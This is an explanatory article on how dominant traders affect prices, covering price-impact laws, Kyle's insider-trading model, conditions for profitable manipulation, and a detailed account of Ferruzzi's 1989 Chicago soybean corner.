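# How exposed are markets to one dominant trader? Evidence from corners, squeezes, spoofing and simulated AI traders

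## What a dominant trader is and how trades move prices

A dominant trader is a person, a firm or a set of jointly controlled computer programs large or skilled enough that its choices change market prices. Real markets have had such traders since the early days of futures trading, though introductory economics usually assumes that every buyer and seller takes the price as given. Pirrong (2017), in *The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation*, counts 124 episodes in the United States between 1867 and 1921 in which a trader used control over the supply of a commodity to distort its price. Congress acted against manipulation of grain futures in 1922 and of securities in 1934. The 1934 law does not define "manipulative", and as late as 2018 federal appeals courts disagreed on whether trading alone, without any lie, could break it.

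### The order book and the market maker

Most stocks trade through an electronic order book, a list of standing orders to buy and sell. A trader who can wait posts a limit order, a commitment to buy or sell up to a certain number of shares at a stated price. The highest price posted by a buyer is the bid, the lowest posted by a seller is the ask, or offer, and the gap between them is the spread. A trader in a hurry instead sends a market order, which the exchange's computer matches with the best price on the other side.

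Market makers are firms that post a bid and an ask at the same time and try to earn the spread by buying at the bid and selling at the ask. Today they are typically high-frequency traders, whose programs constantly revise their quotes. *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* (Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg, 2018) cites an estimate that such firms supply the standing order in 42 percent of trades.

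Very little stock is on offer at the best price at any moment. *The "double" square-root law* (Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the most liquid Tokyo shares, the best quote typically covers about one ten-thousandth of the day's volume. A large buyer who placed a whole order at once would use up the cheapest offers and pay more and more for the rest, so large buyers split their orders into pieces and place them over minutes or hours. Traders call the effect of an order on the price its price impact, and they call a market deep when that impact is low.

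### A futures trade from opening to settlement

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell a fixed amount of something at a later date, at a price agreed now. The buyer has a long position, which gains when the price rises. The seller has a short position, which gains when the price falls. The seller must later close that position by buying the contract back or delivering the goods. A clearing house becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so either party can close their position by making the opposite trade with anyone in the market.

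*The Economic Purpose of Futures Markets and How They Work*, from the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), gives the example of a Kansas wheat farmer who expects to harvest 50,000 bushels. In spring, he sells ten futures contracts for December delivery, each covering 5,000 bushels, at $3.50 a bushel. The contracts are worth $175,000, but he deposits only $6,500 as margin, a bond against his possible losses.

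From then on, the clearing house adjusts his account daily to the exchange's official closing price. CME Group, which runs the main Chicago futures exchanges, summarizes the process in *What is Mark-to-Market?* as "Losers pay winners every day." If wheat rose five cents the day after he sold, the farmer would owe $2,500. He would have to top up his margin or risk losing the position, even though his crop had also become more valuable.

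The harvest turns out to be good everywhere, and the price drops to $3.00. The farmer could deliver his wheat to a location named in the contract, but hauling it there from Kansas would cost too much. Instead, he buys ten contracts at $3.00, which cancel the ten he sold. He earns 50 cents a bushel on 50,000 bushels, or $25,000. If he then sells the crop near home for $3.00 a bushel, he takes in another $150,000, which brings his total to the $3.50 a bushel he wanted in spring. Some contracts replace delivery with cash settlement, in which the losing side pays the difference between the contract price and a reference price at expiry. That would have earned him the same $25,000.

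Few traders deliver, but the possibility of delivery ties the futures price to the price of actual wheat. It also limits what a short can be made to pay, since nobody will buy back a contract for more than it costs to deliver. A trader who holds most of the long contracts and most of the wheat at the delivery point can raise that limit. The Ferruzzi company cornered Chicago soybeans this way in 1989. Cash-settled contracts are instead vulnerable to manipulation of the reference price used to settle them.

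### Why buying raises the price

Using up the cheapest offers explains only the start of a price rise, because new sellers can refill the book. Market makers also raise their quotes as a precaution, because they cannot see who is behind an order. Some buyers have favorable private information about the company and buy only when the ask is too low, so a market maker loses money to them on average. It recovers the money from noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to private information about value. When buy orders outnumber sell orders, the market maker has reason to suspect that some buyers have such information, so it raises both its bid and its ask.

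Fox and colleagues give a hypothetical example. A stock is quoted at $10.00 bid and $10.10 ask. A trader named Mani, who has no special knowledge of the company, buys 1,000 shares a day for ten days. Everyone else's purchases and sales roughly cancel out, so each day the market makers see 1,000 more shares bought than sold and raise their quotes by ten cents. After ten days the stock is quoted at $11.00 bid and $11.10 ask, without any news.

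Large trades also move prices because market makers take on risk. A market maker that sells to a large buyer ends up with a position it did not want, and it asks for a higher price to sell more. Pirrong treats this part of the price impact as temporary, and treats as permanent the part that comes from suspicion that the buyer has private information.

Measurements across many markets agree fairly well on how far an order moves the price. The average impact follows a square-root law:

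impact = Y × σ × √(Q/V)

Here Q is the size of the whole order, V the day's trading volume, σ the day's volatility and Y a constant. An order four times as large moves the price only twice as far, and the time the trader takes to execute it makes little difference. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) puts Y at about 0.7 for Apple shares, or about half that after a correction for how the study pieced orders together from anonymous data. With the higher figure, buying 1 percent of a day's volume moves the price by 7 percent of the day's volatility, and buying 10 percent moves it by about 22 percent of that volatility.

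Researchers disagree about why trades move prices. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) contrasts the traditional view, that prices follow traders because traders are on average informed, with the view that prices react statistically to any flow of orders, informed or not. Maitrier and colleagues tested this on Tokyo exchange records from 2012 to 2018, which identify the trader behind every order. When they shuffled the identities at random, creating large "orders" that nobody had planned, the square-root curve stayed the same. They conclude that impact is essentially mechanical. The result seems less damaging to the traditional view than this conclusion implies, because a market maker who cannot see identities has to treat every order as possibly informed. Under either view, a buyer with no information moves the price. The study also found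 that the effect of a single order fades with the square root of elapsed time, which makes it harder to profit by pushing a price up and waiting to sell.

### Capital, information and the reactions of others

Every order has some impact on prices, so dominance is a matter of degree. A trader starts to be dominant when it has to account for the effect of its own trades in planning them. Its dominance can come from different strengths.

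A trader with more capital can withstand losses that force others to close their positions. In a model by Brunnermeier and Pedersen that Pirrong describes, some investors hold long positions with little money in reserve. A richer trader sells heavily, and the falling price forces those investors to sell too, which pushes the price down further. The richer trader then buys back at the lower price. It only needs to know that the others will run out of money first, not what the asset is worth.

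A trader with better information, or better predictions from the same information, can buy before the price adjusts. The advantage may come from careful study of public facts, a leak from inside the company, or speed in the moments after an announcement.

A trader may also be better at predicting how others will react. Many investors leave stop orders, which trigger a purchase or sale automatically once the price reaches a set level. A trader who guesses where the stops are can push the price to that level, trigger a wave of automatic buying and sell to those buyers. The economist Adam Clark-Joseph found that eight high-frequency traders in S&P 500 futures regularly lost money on small orders and at times made a great deal on runs of large ones. He interprets the small orders as probes. As Fox and colleagues describe the strategy, the trader first forecasts that a batch of buy orders is about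 to arrive, then sends small orders to learn whether few contracts are on offer and new offers are slow to appear. If so, it buys aggressively and sells to the buyers it was expecting. The evidence is indirect, since nobody observed the firms' intentions, but it is consistent with a trader accepting losses on small orders to learn how the market will respond.

### Prediction and distortion

A trader can make money and raise the price of wheat by foreseeing a shortage and buying early, or by creating an artificial shortage. Pirrong defines manipulation as "intentional conduct that causes market prices to diverge from their competitive level", and by that definition moving a price is not in itself manipulation. Trading on good information moves the price toward what the asset is worth, which helps other people plan. For example, a farmer who sees the higher wheat price may plant more.

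One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that their trades didn't move prices. The forecaster would earn more, because it could buy its whole position at the old price, but Mani would earn nothing, because all his profit comes from moving the price.

Prediction still costs other people money. When market makers expect more of the traders they face to be informed, they widen their spreads to cover their losses to those traders, and noise traders pay the wider spread. Fox and colleagues think this cost is justified when the informed trader has done its own research, because the market gets more accurate prices. They think it is not justified when the trader uses a company's inside information, even though that also makes prices more accurate.

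An investor who buys an undervalued stock and sells once the price has caught up can leave the same trading record as Mani. Fox and colleagues would therefore punish buying and reselling like Mani's only if someone can prove that the trader had good reason, when buying, to expect the sales to move the price less than the purchases.

### Action, information and trade

*Stock Price Manipulation* (Allen and Gale, 1992) introduced the usual classification of manipulation into three types. Action-based manipulation changes the real or apparent value of the asset. In the paper's example, managers of the American Steel and Wire Company sold its stock short, announced that they were closing the mills, bought the stock back after it fell, and reopened the mills. Information-based manipulation relies on false or misleading statements, as when traders in the early Chicago grain market spread rumors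 that grain in the elevators was spoiling. Trade-based manipulation uses only buying and selling.

The 1934 Act made the first two kinds harder by banning false statements and short sales by a company's own managers. That left the question of whether a trader could profit from trading alone. One reason to doubt it is that buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it back down, so the trader buys high and sells low. Aggarwal and Wu (2006), in *Stock Market Manipulations*, call this the unraveling problem. In the example above, Mani makes money only because Fox and colleagues assume that his purchases raise the quotes by ten cents a day while his sales lower them by five. He buys at an average of $10.55, sells at about $10.75 and takes roughly $2,000 from the market makers. If his sales had lowered the quotes by ten cents a day, he would have made nothing.

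Allen and Gale showed that a trader without information can profit if investors think it may have some. Allen and Gorton (1991), in *Stock Price Manipulation, Market Microstructure and Asymmetric Information*, offered a reason why purchases move prices more than sales do. People often have to sell because they need cash, but they can usually choose when to buy, so a purchase at an unusual time looks more like inside knowledge than a sale does. Pirrong objects that such profits would attract imitators, whose uninformed buying would make purchases less informative and reduce the difference in price response that the strategy relies on.

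Aggarwal and Wu collected 142 manipulation cases that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, brought between 1990 and 2001. Prices were higher when the manipulators sold than when they bought. But most cases involved small, thinly traded stocks, and most also involved rumors or sham trades, so they provide little evidence about the effects of trading alone. The sample also excludes manipulators the regulator did not catch.

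Trade-based manipulation becomes much easier when the trader holds a second position whose payoff depends on the manipulated price, because the trader can lose money on the trades and still profit overall. The hedge fund Amaranth held natural gas swaps, private contracts whose payoff depended on the final settlement prices of the February, March and April 2006 futures. Pirrong writes that Amaranth sold large volumes of each futures contract in its last half hour of trading, which lowered the settlement price and raised the value of the swaps. The harm to other traders can far exceed the manipulator's profit. In 2008, the CFTC brought an enforcement action against the trading firm Optiver over a related scheme in oil and gasoline futures. The CFTC put the firm's profit at $1 million to $2 million, but the price changes altered the value of other people's positions by orders of magnitude more.

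Corners fit this scheme less neatly. In a corner, a trader controls nearly all the supply that others need to settle their contracts. A squeeze is a milder version in which short sellers must pay an inflated price to close their positions. Both could be classed as action-based, since the trader demands more deliveries than the market can easily supply, but Pirrong puts them in a separate class, market power manipulation, because they have mattered so much in commodities. Spoofers mislead others about supply and demand by placing orders they intend to cancel. Spoofing falls somewhere between information-based and trade-based manipulation because the order itself conveys the false information.

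### Five questions for every case

We can compare episodes this different by asking the same questions about each one: what advantage the trader had, who lost money, which rule or gap in the rules allowed it, how people noticed it, and what ended it.

Aggarwal and Wu recount a trade on August 2, 2004, in which Citigroup placed orders to sell 11 billion euros' worth of some 200 European government bonds within two minutes on an electronic system called MTS. Citigroup had the advantage of size, and it understood how the bond dealers on the other side had to behave. A rule meant to keep the market liquid obliged the dealers to go on quoting prices within a narrow spread, so they couldn't mark prices down quickly. Citigroup bought back 4 billion euros' worth before many of them stopped trading, and it made a profit of 15 million euros at the dealers' expense. No regulator had to discover the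 trade, because the dealers had the bonds on their own books.

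## How much a better-informed trader can earn in theory

Citigroup's advantage in the bond trade was size. A trader may instead have better information, but each purchase moves the price toward the value that only the trader knows, which makes the next purchase less profitable. In *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, Kyle (1985) worked out how such a trader should trade and how much it can expect to make, using a model that economists still build on.

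### One informed trader

Kyle's market has three kinds of participant. One trader knows exactly what a stock will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers take the other side of every order, and competition among them drives their average profit to zero.

In the simplest version, trading happens once. The informed trader and the noise traders place their orders at the same time, and the informed trader doesn't know what the noise traders will order. The market makers see only total purchases minus total sales. They set one price for everyone, equal to their best estimate of the stock's value based on that figure.

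Two numbers describe this market. Value uncertainty, s, is the standard deviation of the stock's value around its starting price, roughly how wrong that price tends to be. Noise volume, u, is the standard deviation of the noise traders' net order. Because u measures the imbalance between buying and selling, a million shares of random buying matched by a million shares of random selling does not help hide the informed trader's order.

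Suppose the market makers raise the price by λ dollars for each share in the total. The noise orders cancel out on average, so an informed trader who buys x shares expects to raise the price by λx. If the stock is worth d dollars more than its starting price, the expected profit is

(d − λx) × x

The profit is zero if the trader buys nothing, and zero again at x = d/λ, where the trader's own buying has pushed the price up to the true value. The most profitable order is halfway between, at x = d/(2λ).

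The market makers know that the trader will reason this way, and they choose λ accordingly. Kyle assumes that the value and the noise orders both follow normal distributions, so the best estimate of the value rises in a straight line with the total order. The slope of that line is the covariance of the value and the total order, divided by the variance of the total order:

λ = [s²/(2λ)] / [s²/(4λ²) + u²]

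Solving for λ gives a price impact of s/(2u). For a given d, the informed trader's profit is d²/(4λ). Since d² averages s², the trader's expected profit is su/2.

If s is $2 and u is 100,000 shares, the price moves one cent for every thousand shares. A trader who knows that a stock starting at $50 is worth $52 buys 100,000 shares, expects to pay $51 a share and has an expected profit of $100,000. Buying only 50,000 shares would reduce the expected profit to $75,000. So would buying 150,000, because the expected price would rise to $51.50. The trader would expect to make $400,000 if the stock were worth $54 and nothing if it were worth $50. The average expected profit over all possible values is $100,000.

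The informed trader's order is typically as large as the noise traders' net order, so the market makers attribute half of any total to the informed trader. If the total is a net purchase of 100,000 shares, they guess that the informed trader bought 50,000. They know that the trader buys 50,000 shares for each dollar by which the stock is underpriced, so they raise the price by $1. Half the private information reaches the price in the sense that the variance of the market makers' error falls by half, from s² to s²/2.

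The noise traders lose exactly what the informed trader gains. On average, their own trades move prices against them, and they have no information to make up for it. If their volume doubles, a trade of a given size moves the price half as much, so the informed trader doubles its order and its profit doubles. The trader's capital doesn't appear in the formula. Once it can afford the most profitable order, more money doesn't increase its profit, because the volume of uninformed trading sets the limit.

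### Rivals with the same information

Aalto University's *Kyle (1985) and Admati and Pfleiderer (1988)*, a set of lecture notes, covers a version of the model with several informed traders. If n traders all know the true value, their combined expected profit is su × √n/(n + 1), and the share of the private information that reaches the price is n/(n + 1). With the same s and u as before, that gives:

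| Informed traders | Price impact per 1,000 shares | Combined profit | Profit each | Information in the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 cent | $100,000 | $100,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.94 cents | $94,300 | $47,100 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.80 cents | $80,000 | $20,000 | 80% |
| 9 | 0.60 cents | $60,000 | $6,700 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.20 cents | $19,800 | $198 | 99% |

The combined profit falls slowly at first, but a trader who loses its monopoly to three rivals loses four fifths of its own income.

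The four could do better by agreeing to split the single trader's order. When the stock is worth $52, each would buy 25,000 shares and make $25,000. But each would be tempted to cheat by buying more. If the market makers keep moving the price by one cent per thousand shares, a trader who expects the other three to keep to the agreement does best by buying 62,500 shares, which makes that trader about $39,000 and leaves the others with about $15,600 each. Collusion may not be worth attempting when informed traders are very unsure how much noise trading to expect. *Competition and Collusion Among Strategic Traders Who Face Uncertainty* (Banerjee and Malikov, 2025) shows that one competing trader can expect to earn more in that case than a whole group of colluding traders would earn together.

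Real traders rarely know exactly the same things. Lambert, Ostrovsky and Panov (2017), in *Strategic Trading in Informationally Complex Environments*, solved the one-period model for almost any pattern of information. They found that when many traders know one thing and a few know another, the outcome approaches, as the larger group grows, what would happen if the market makers knew that group's information themselves. In the formula for profit, then, s should cover only the uncertainty that remains after accounting for what many others know, so a firm earns little from excellent forecasts if a hundred competitors have the same ones.

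Noise traders may also adapt. In the 1988 model by Admati and Pfleiderer that the Aalto notes describe, some noise traders can choose when to trade, and they trade at the same times to share the cost of dealing with informed traders. The extra volume attracts more informed traders, whose competition lowers the price impact further. Admati and Pfleiderer offered this as a reason why stock trading bunches in the morning and afternoon. A trader with unique information could hide its orders best in those busy hours, but at other times it would have less volume to hide them in than the day's total suggests.

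### Trading repeatedly

Kyle also modeled trading over many rounds in a day, with the same total noise volume. The informed trader weighs the profit on an early order against the information the order reveals, so it spreads its purchases out. As the rounds get closer together, the price impact settles at a constant s/u, and information enters the price at a steady rate until the price reaches the true value at the close. Expected profit is su, or $200,000 in the example, which is exactly twice the single-round profit.

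In Kyle's formulas, half of this profit comes from buying in small pieces while the price climbs toward the true value. The other half comes from trading against noise traders whenever they push the price away from that value. A trader who knew the stock was worth exactly its starting price could therefore still expect to make $100,000.

Competition reduces informed traders' profits much more over many rounds of trading than in a single round. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, found that traders with identical information race to use it before the others do. As the time between rounds approaches zero, the price reflects the information immediately and price impact disappears. The informed traders then earn nothing because noise traders, the source of their profits, no longer lose money.

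Rivals with different pieces of information behave less predictably. Vives (2009), in *Information and Learning in Markets*, summarizes a 1996 model by Foster and Viswanathan in which each informed trader can learn from the others' orders. Rivals learn more from aggressive trading than market makers do, so the informed traders hold back and wait for each other. Vives also cites a continuous-time version in which, after some point in the day, prices are less accurate than they would be with one informed trader. Choi and Larsen (2026), in *Existence and convergence of discrete-time Kyle models with multiple insiders*, gave the first proof that the 1996 model has an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no trader would want to depart. They also showed that the model approaches the continuous-time version as trading becomes more frequent.

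A disclosure rule can also cut the profit. Vives describes a model by Huddart, Hughes and Levine in which the informed trader must publish each trade before the next round. If it traded only on its information, the first disclosure would reveal everything it knew, so it adds random purchases and sales to disguise its informed orders. Disclosure makes prices more accurate and the market deeper. Adding up the model's profit per round gives su/2 for the day, however many rounds there are. For a trader who could otherwise trade continuously, disclosure halves the profit, from $200,000 to $100,000.

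### Many markets, and two very profitable firms

Kyle's cap applies to one asset and one piece of information. A firm with an equally good and unrelated advantage in each of 1,000 such stocks could expect to make $100 million in total from one round of trading in each, and could repeat this whenever it had new information. Its results would also be steadier, because gains in some stocks would offset losses in others. Trading many stocks is therefore the main way for a trader to get past the limits of any single market, and it makes extra capital useful again.

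If there is a ceiling on how many dollars a trader can earn, a very successful fund should eventually return money to its investors instead of reinvesting it. Renaissance Technologies did this with its Medallion fund, which it closed to outsiders and kept at around $10 billion by paying out profits. Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), puts Medallion's average return from 1988 to 2018 at 66 percent a year before fees. At that rate, $1 million compounding for the whole period would have grown to trillions of dollars. Medallion's payouts are good evidence that even an exceptional set of strategies can profitably invest only a limited amount of money. They are weaker evidence for Kyle's explanation of the limit, since market makers who charge more for taking on risk would also make large orders unprofitable.

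Jane Street, which trades with its own capital across many markets, had net trading revenue of about $20.5 billion in 2024, roughly double the previous year's, according to figures disclosed to investors in its debt. Much of its business is market making, so this total mixes income from spreads with income from better predictions. Kyle's formula covers only the second kind, because the market makers in his model earn nothing. Such fast growth is compatible with a cap on earnings in each market, since the cap rises with volatility and uninformed volume and a firm can add markets, but it suggests that the cap is not a fixed limit on what one firm can earn.

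### Round trips without information

Mani, the hypothetical trader with no information, made money only because his purchases moved the price more than his sales did. In *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, Huberman and Stanzl asked more generally when an uninformed trader can expect to profit from a round trip, a series of purchases and sales that leaves the trader's holdings unchanged.

A trade's price impact can be split into a temporary part and a permanent part, which carries over to later trades. If prices react to trades in the same way in every period, round trips can be unprofitable only if the permanent impact is linear. This means that doubling an order must double its permanent impact, and a sale must permanently lower the price by as much as an equal purchase raises it.

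For example, a trader buys one lot four times, starting from a price of $100 per lot. Each purchase raises the price by $1, and every trade fills midway between the price before it and the price after it. The trader pays $100.50, $101.50, $102.50 and $103.50, for a total of $408, and the price is now $104. The trader then sells all four lots at once. With linear impact, the sale lowers the price by $4, so it fills at $102 per lot and brings in $408, for no profit. If the sale instead lowers the price by the square root of four, or $2, it fills at $103 per lot and brings in $412, for a profit of $4. With nine lots traded the same way, the profit would be $27.

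Huberman and Stanzl prove their condition by finding a profitable round trip for every departure from linear price impact. If large orders move the price less per share than small ones, the trader buys in small pieces and sells in a block. If large orders move it more per share, the trader buys in blocks and sells in small pieces. If purchases have more impact than sales, the trader makes the same purchase many times, then makes equally many sales of the same size. The gain grows with the square of the number of repetitions, so it eventually exceeds the trading costs.

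Jarrow examined the same problem in 1992 and showed that a large trader cannot make a riskless profit if the price depends only on the trader's current holdings, and not on the trades that led to them. Mani's market does not meet this condition, because his purchases raise the price more than his sales lower it. He ends up with no shares, as he began, but the price is 50 cents higher.

Several studies of large stock trades have found that purchases move prices more than sales do. Taken literally, those estimates imply that anyone who buys and resells on a large enough scale could make unlimited profits, but Huberman and Stanzl suggest that the estimates may have missed changes in price impact over time.

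Changes in price impact over time can themselves create opportunities for profit. In one of Huberman and Stanzl's examples, a stock starts at $10, and each share bought raises the price by $1 in the first two rounds, but trades don't move the price in the third. A trader buys ten shares at $20 and ten more at $30, then sells all twenty at $30 and makes $100. If a market deepens too quickly, a trader can push the price up while trading is thin and sell when it is heavy. The economist Fischer Black had conjectured that uninformed traders could manipulate prices in Kyle's model, but Huberman and Stanzl show that they cannot, because price impact in that model stays almost constant.

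A trader active in several markets can also profit from the effect of trades in one asset on the price of another. Suppose buying a share of A or B raises its own price by $1, and buying a share of A also raises the price of B by 50 cents, while buying B does not affect the price of A. A trader who buys three shares of B, buys eight of A, sells the three of B and then sells the eight of A makes $1, losing $8 on A and gaining $9 on B. Each asset's own price impact is linear, so someone who studied the two markets separately would miss this opportunity. To rule it out, buying A must affect the price of B exactly as much as buying B affects the price of A.

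The square-root law measured in real markets resembles the profitable case, but it applies to a trader's whole order, however it is split. Buying the four lots one at a time would therefore raise the price by only about $2 in total, and the round trip would lose money. The impact also fades after the order ends, and Huberman and Stanzl's condition allows temporary impact to be nonlinear. Random price movements make any remaining opportunity harder to find, although *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) reports that a learning program found profitable round trips in a simulated market with moderate volatility.

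These conditions offer less protection when the trader holds derivatives that gain from the price change, as Amaranth did. The models also assume that market makers will always sell at prices that rise smoothly with demand. But short sellers who must deliver a commodity in a few days may have only one trader to buy it from.

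## The Ferruzzi soybean corner of 1989

In the summer of 1989, people who had sold soybean futures in Chicago faced a dominant trader, the Italian conglomerate Ferruzzi. It was one of the world's largest soybean processors and exporters, and had bought the American processor Central Soya two years earlier. Ferruzzi came to hold more than half of the outstanding July contracts and most of the soybeans available for delivery to settle them.

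### Two contracts and an emergency order

In 1988 the United States had its worst drought in more than fifty years, and forecasters expected soybean stocks to almost run out before the 1989 harvest. The CFTC barred speculators from holding more than three million bushels of futures, but it exempted companies that were hedging. Ferruzzi obtained an exemption on the grounds that it needed soybeans for its plants and its exports.

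Federal judge Norgle put Ferruzzi's holdings in mid-May 1989 at 16 to 17 million bushels of May futures, about 90 percent of the outstanding long contracts (*In Re Soybean Futures Litigation*, 1995). Ferruzzi also owned at least 14.5 million bushels of actual soybeans in Chicago and Toledo, the two places where shorts could deliver. The CFTC and the exchange, the Chicago Board of Trade, noticed because they monitor large traders' positions. On May 18, the day before trading in the May contract ended, the CFTC withdrew Ferruzzi's exemption. By then Ferruzzi had already sold many of its May contracts and replaced them with July contracts.

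Regulators spent the next six weeks asking Ferruzzi to reduce its July position. In *Chicago Futures Market* (1990), GAO, the auditing office of Congress, counted at least ten requests from the CFTC and six from the exchange. On July 10 Ferruzzi still held over 85 percent of the deliverable soybeans and 22 million bushels of July futures, five times as much as the next largest trader. It told the exchange it would keep its contracts unless it could buy enough soybeans elsewhere.

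After trading closed on July 11, the exchange issued its first emergency order in a decade. Anyone with more than three million bushels of July futures had to sell a fifth of the position each day and hold no more than three million by July 18 and one million by July 20, the last day of trading. Only Ferruzzi held that much. Soybean futures fell 5 percent in one day, to $6.86 a bushel, as Time reported in *Ferruzzi's Big Pot of Beans*. Ferruzzi asked a court to block the order and lost, and by July 20 it had sold almost all of its position.

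### Why shorts pay, and when a corner is profitable

As with the Kansas farmer's wheat, a short will pay no more to buy back a soybean contract than delivery would cost. That cost rises with the amount delivered. The first shorts to deliver can use soybeans already in Chicago, but later ones have to fetch them from farther away and outbid the local buyers there. A trader with a large enough position can insist on so many deliveries that the last bushel is very expensive to bring in. All the shorts who have not delivered will then pay that price per bushel to buy back their contracts.

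Afterward, the trader owns a large stock of soybeans in a city that has no use for them. The trader has to sell them at a depressed price, which is called burying the corpse. Pirrong (2004), in *Detecting Manipulation in Futures Markets*, credits the phrase to the meat magnate and grain trader P. D. Armour, who compared cornering a market to killing someone and said the killing was easy but "the trouble is disposing of the corpse."

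We can see when this is profitable by putting invented numbers into the supply and demand curves in Pirrong's *Squeeze Play* (2008). Suppose that without a corner, Chicago would take in 10 million bushels at $7.00 each. Each additional million bushels raises the cost of bringing in the last bushel by ten cents and lowers the resale price by ten cents. One trader has bought contracts for 40 million bushels at $7.00. It takes delivery on some contracts and sells the rest back to the shorts at the cost of bringing in the last bushel delivered.

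| Bushels delivered | Price shorts pay | Resale price | Gain on contracts | Loss on soybeans | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $7.00 | $7.00 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 12 million | $7.20 | $6.80 | $5.6 million | $2.4 million | $3.2 million |
| 15 million | $7.50 | $6.50 | $12.5 million | $7.5 million | $5 million |
| 20 million | $8.00 | $6.00 | $20 million | $20 million | $0 |
| 25 million | $8.50 | $5.50 | $22.5 million | $37.5 million | −$15 million |

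The trader does best by taking 15 million bushels. If it held contracts for only 20 million, it could not profit. Taking 15 million would leave it 5 million to sell at the higher price, so it would gain $2.5 million on those sales and lose $7.5 million on the soybeans.

The shorts lose much more than the trader gains. If other people hold long contracts for another 10 million bushels, the shorts owe 50 million bushels in total and lose 50 cents on each, or $25 million. The dominant trader gets $5 million of this, and the other longs get $5 million by selling at the same inflated price. Owners of soybeans gain about $6.25 million as a group, and so do the people who buy the glut afterward. The remaining $2.5 million is wasted on producing and hauling soybeans that are worth less in Chicago than they cost to bring there.

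Many of the losers are hedgers. A merchant storing soybeans in Iowa might sell Chicago futures to protect against a fall in price. Normally, if the futures price rises, so does the value of the stored soybeans. In a corner, the Chicago price rises much more than the Iowa price, so the merchant loses more on the futures than the soybeans gain in value.

A trader can reduce the cost of disposing of the goods after a corner by agreeing in advance to sell them at a fixed price, or by holding them to use in cornering the next contract. In nineteenth-century Chicago, some traders who had cornered pork ribs cut up the ribs they received so that nobody could deliver them again.

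The main danger for the trader is that more goods arrive than expected. If the trader in the example asks $7.50 but each additional million bushels raises the cost of delivery by only five cents, the shorts deliver 20 million bushels instead of 15 million. The resale price then drops to $6.00, and the trader loses $10 million.

### Buying the position unseen

Why would anyone sell contracts to a trader who is going to corner them? If the shorts in the example had foreseen the corner, they would have asked $7.50 from the start. The trader would have lost $15 million by buying 15 million bushels at $7.50 and reselling them at $6.50.

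Pirrong answered the question in 1995 by adapting Kyle's model. In the first of two trading rounds, noise traders send random orders, the would-be cornerer adds an order, and a market maker sees only the total. If the cornerer always bought enough to corner the market, the market maker would charge the cornered price. The cornerer therefore randomizes, sometimes buying and sometimes selling, and sometimes ends up with too few contracts to corner the market. The market maker raises its price somewhat after heavy buying, but not enough to make every corner unprofitable. In the second round the contract expires, and a cornerer with a large enough position no longer needs to hide it.

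The possibility of a corner costs noise traders money even when no corner happens. Any surge of buying might be the start of one, so the market maker moves its price in response to everyone's orders. Without that possibility, orders in this model would not move the price at all, because nobody has private information about the value of the goods.

The model also implies that a busier market can be easier to corner, because more ordinary trading makes a large purchase easier to conceal, just as it lets Kyle's informed trader buy more. Trade-based manipulation, by contrast, is easier in a thin market, where prices are easier to move. The markets most exposed to corners are therefore those with heavy trading and a small delivery point. Traders used Chicago futures to hedge soybeans from all over the world, but the city's last soybean processor had closed in 1982, and in 1989 Iowa held the largest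 stocks in the country.

According to Pirrong, Ferruzzi built a position five times deliverable supply while accounting for less than 1 percent of trading in the July contract. Its share of trading was small because it bought and held, while short-term traders buy and sell the same contracts repeatedly. The factor of five depends on which soybeans count as deliverable. Ferruzzi's 22 million bushels of futures were about 2.4 times the 9.2 million bushels held in Chicago in early July, but many times the small part of that stock that Ferruzzi didn't own.

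Regulators knew of the purchases by mid-May, and in the last week of May nearly all soybean processors stopped basing their bids on the July price because they expected a squeeze. Some large firms bought back their July contracts, but shorts still owed more than 40 million bushels on July 10.

One possible reason is that each small short wanted the others to settle first. In Pirrong's 2008 model, a short that buys back early leaves the dominant trader with a smaller position, which lowers the final price for everyone who waited. If all the shorts are small, they all wait until the end. A large short has more reason to make a deal early, because it keeps more of the benefit.

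Corners may not require secrecy. Pirrong (2007), in *Cornered*, modeled a market where everyone can see the large trader's position. Hedgers still sell to that trader because they want protection against falling prices and a squeeze will happen only if supplies turn out to be tight. This model resembles July 1989 more closely than one of complete concealment does, though Ferruzzi would probably have paid more if everyone had known its plans.

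### Evidence from prices and barges

Pirrong looked at relative prices because a shortage can raise soybean prices even when nobody has cornered the market. A drought or an export boom should raise prices in many places and for many delivery dates, whereas a corner creates extra demand only in Chicago and only until the contract expires.

Pirrong (2004) used daily prices from 1982 to 1995 to estimate how each contract's price normally moved with four other prices: those of September soybean futures, November soybean futures, cash soybeans in central Illinois, and the oil and meal that a bushel of soybeans yields. He then added up the part of the 1989 price changes that those four prices did not explain.

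| Dates | Contract | What happened | Unexplained change |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2–8 | May | Ferruzzi took large deliveries | +2.8% |
| May 23–30 | July | Traders came to expect a July squeeze | +3.2% |
| July 12 | July | First trading day after the emergency order | −1.75% |
| July 18–19 | July | Traders feared Ferruzzi would defy the order | +3.2% |
| July 20 | July | Ferruzzi had sold almost everything | −6.4% |

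Pirrong calculates that such changes would be extremely unlikely in a competitive market. He probably underestimates their likelihood, because he chose periods in which he already knew something unusual had happened. But he also compared the May rise with every five-day period in the May data from other years, and it was four standard deviations above the largest. The fall on July 20 was the biggest unexplained fall in the July data.

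Cash prices changed in the same way. Pirrong reports that soybeans in Chicago went from costing the same as those in New Orleans to costing 50 cents a bushel less when the July contract expired. Between 1984 and 1989, soybeans of the same grade had cost an average of 30 cents more in New Orleans, the main export port. Relative to that average, Chicago soybeans went from expensive to cheap, as would be expected if a corner had left a glut behind.

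The movement of soybeans is harder to explain away. During the last week of May deliveries, Chicago received 1.3 million bushels more than past patterns predicted. Over the next three weeks, 3.1 million bushels more than predicted left the city. Barges carried soybeans up the Illinois River to Chicago, a route almost none normally take, while other barges carried soybeans down the river. A lake ship brought soybeans west to Chicago, and soon after, Ferruzzi loaded another ship to take soybeans east to a plant in Canada.

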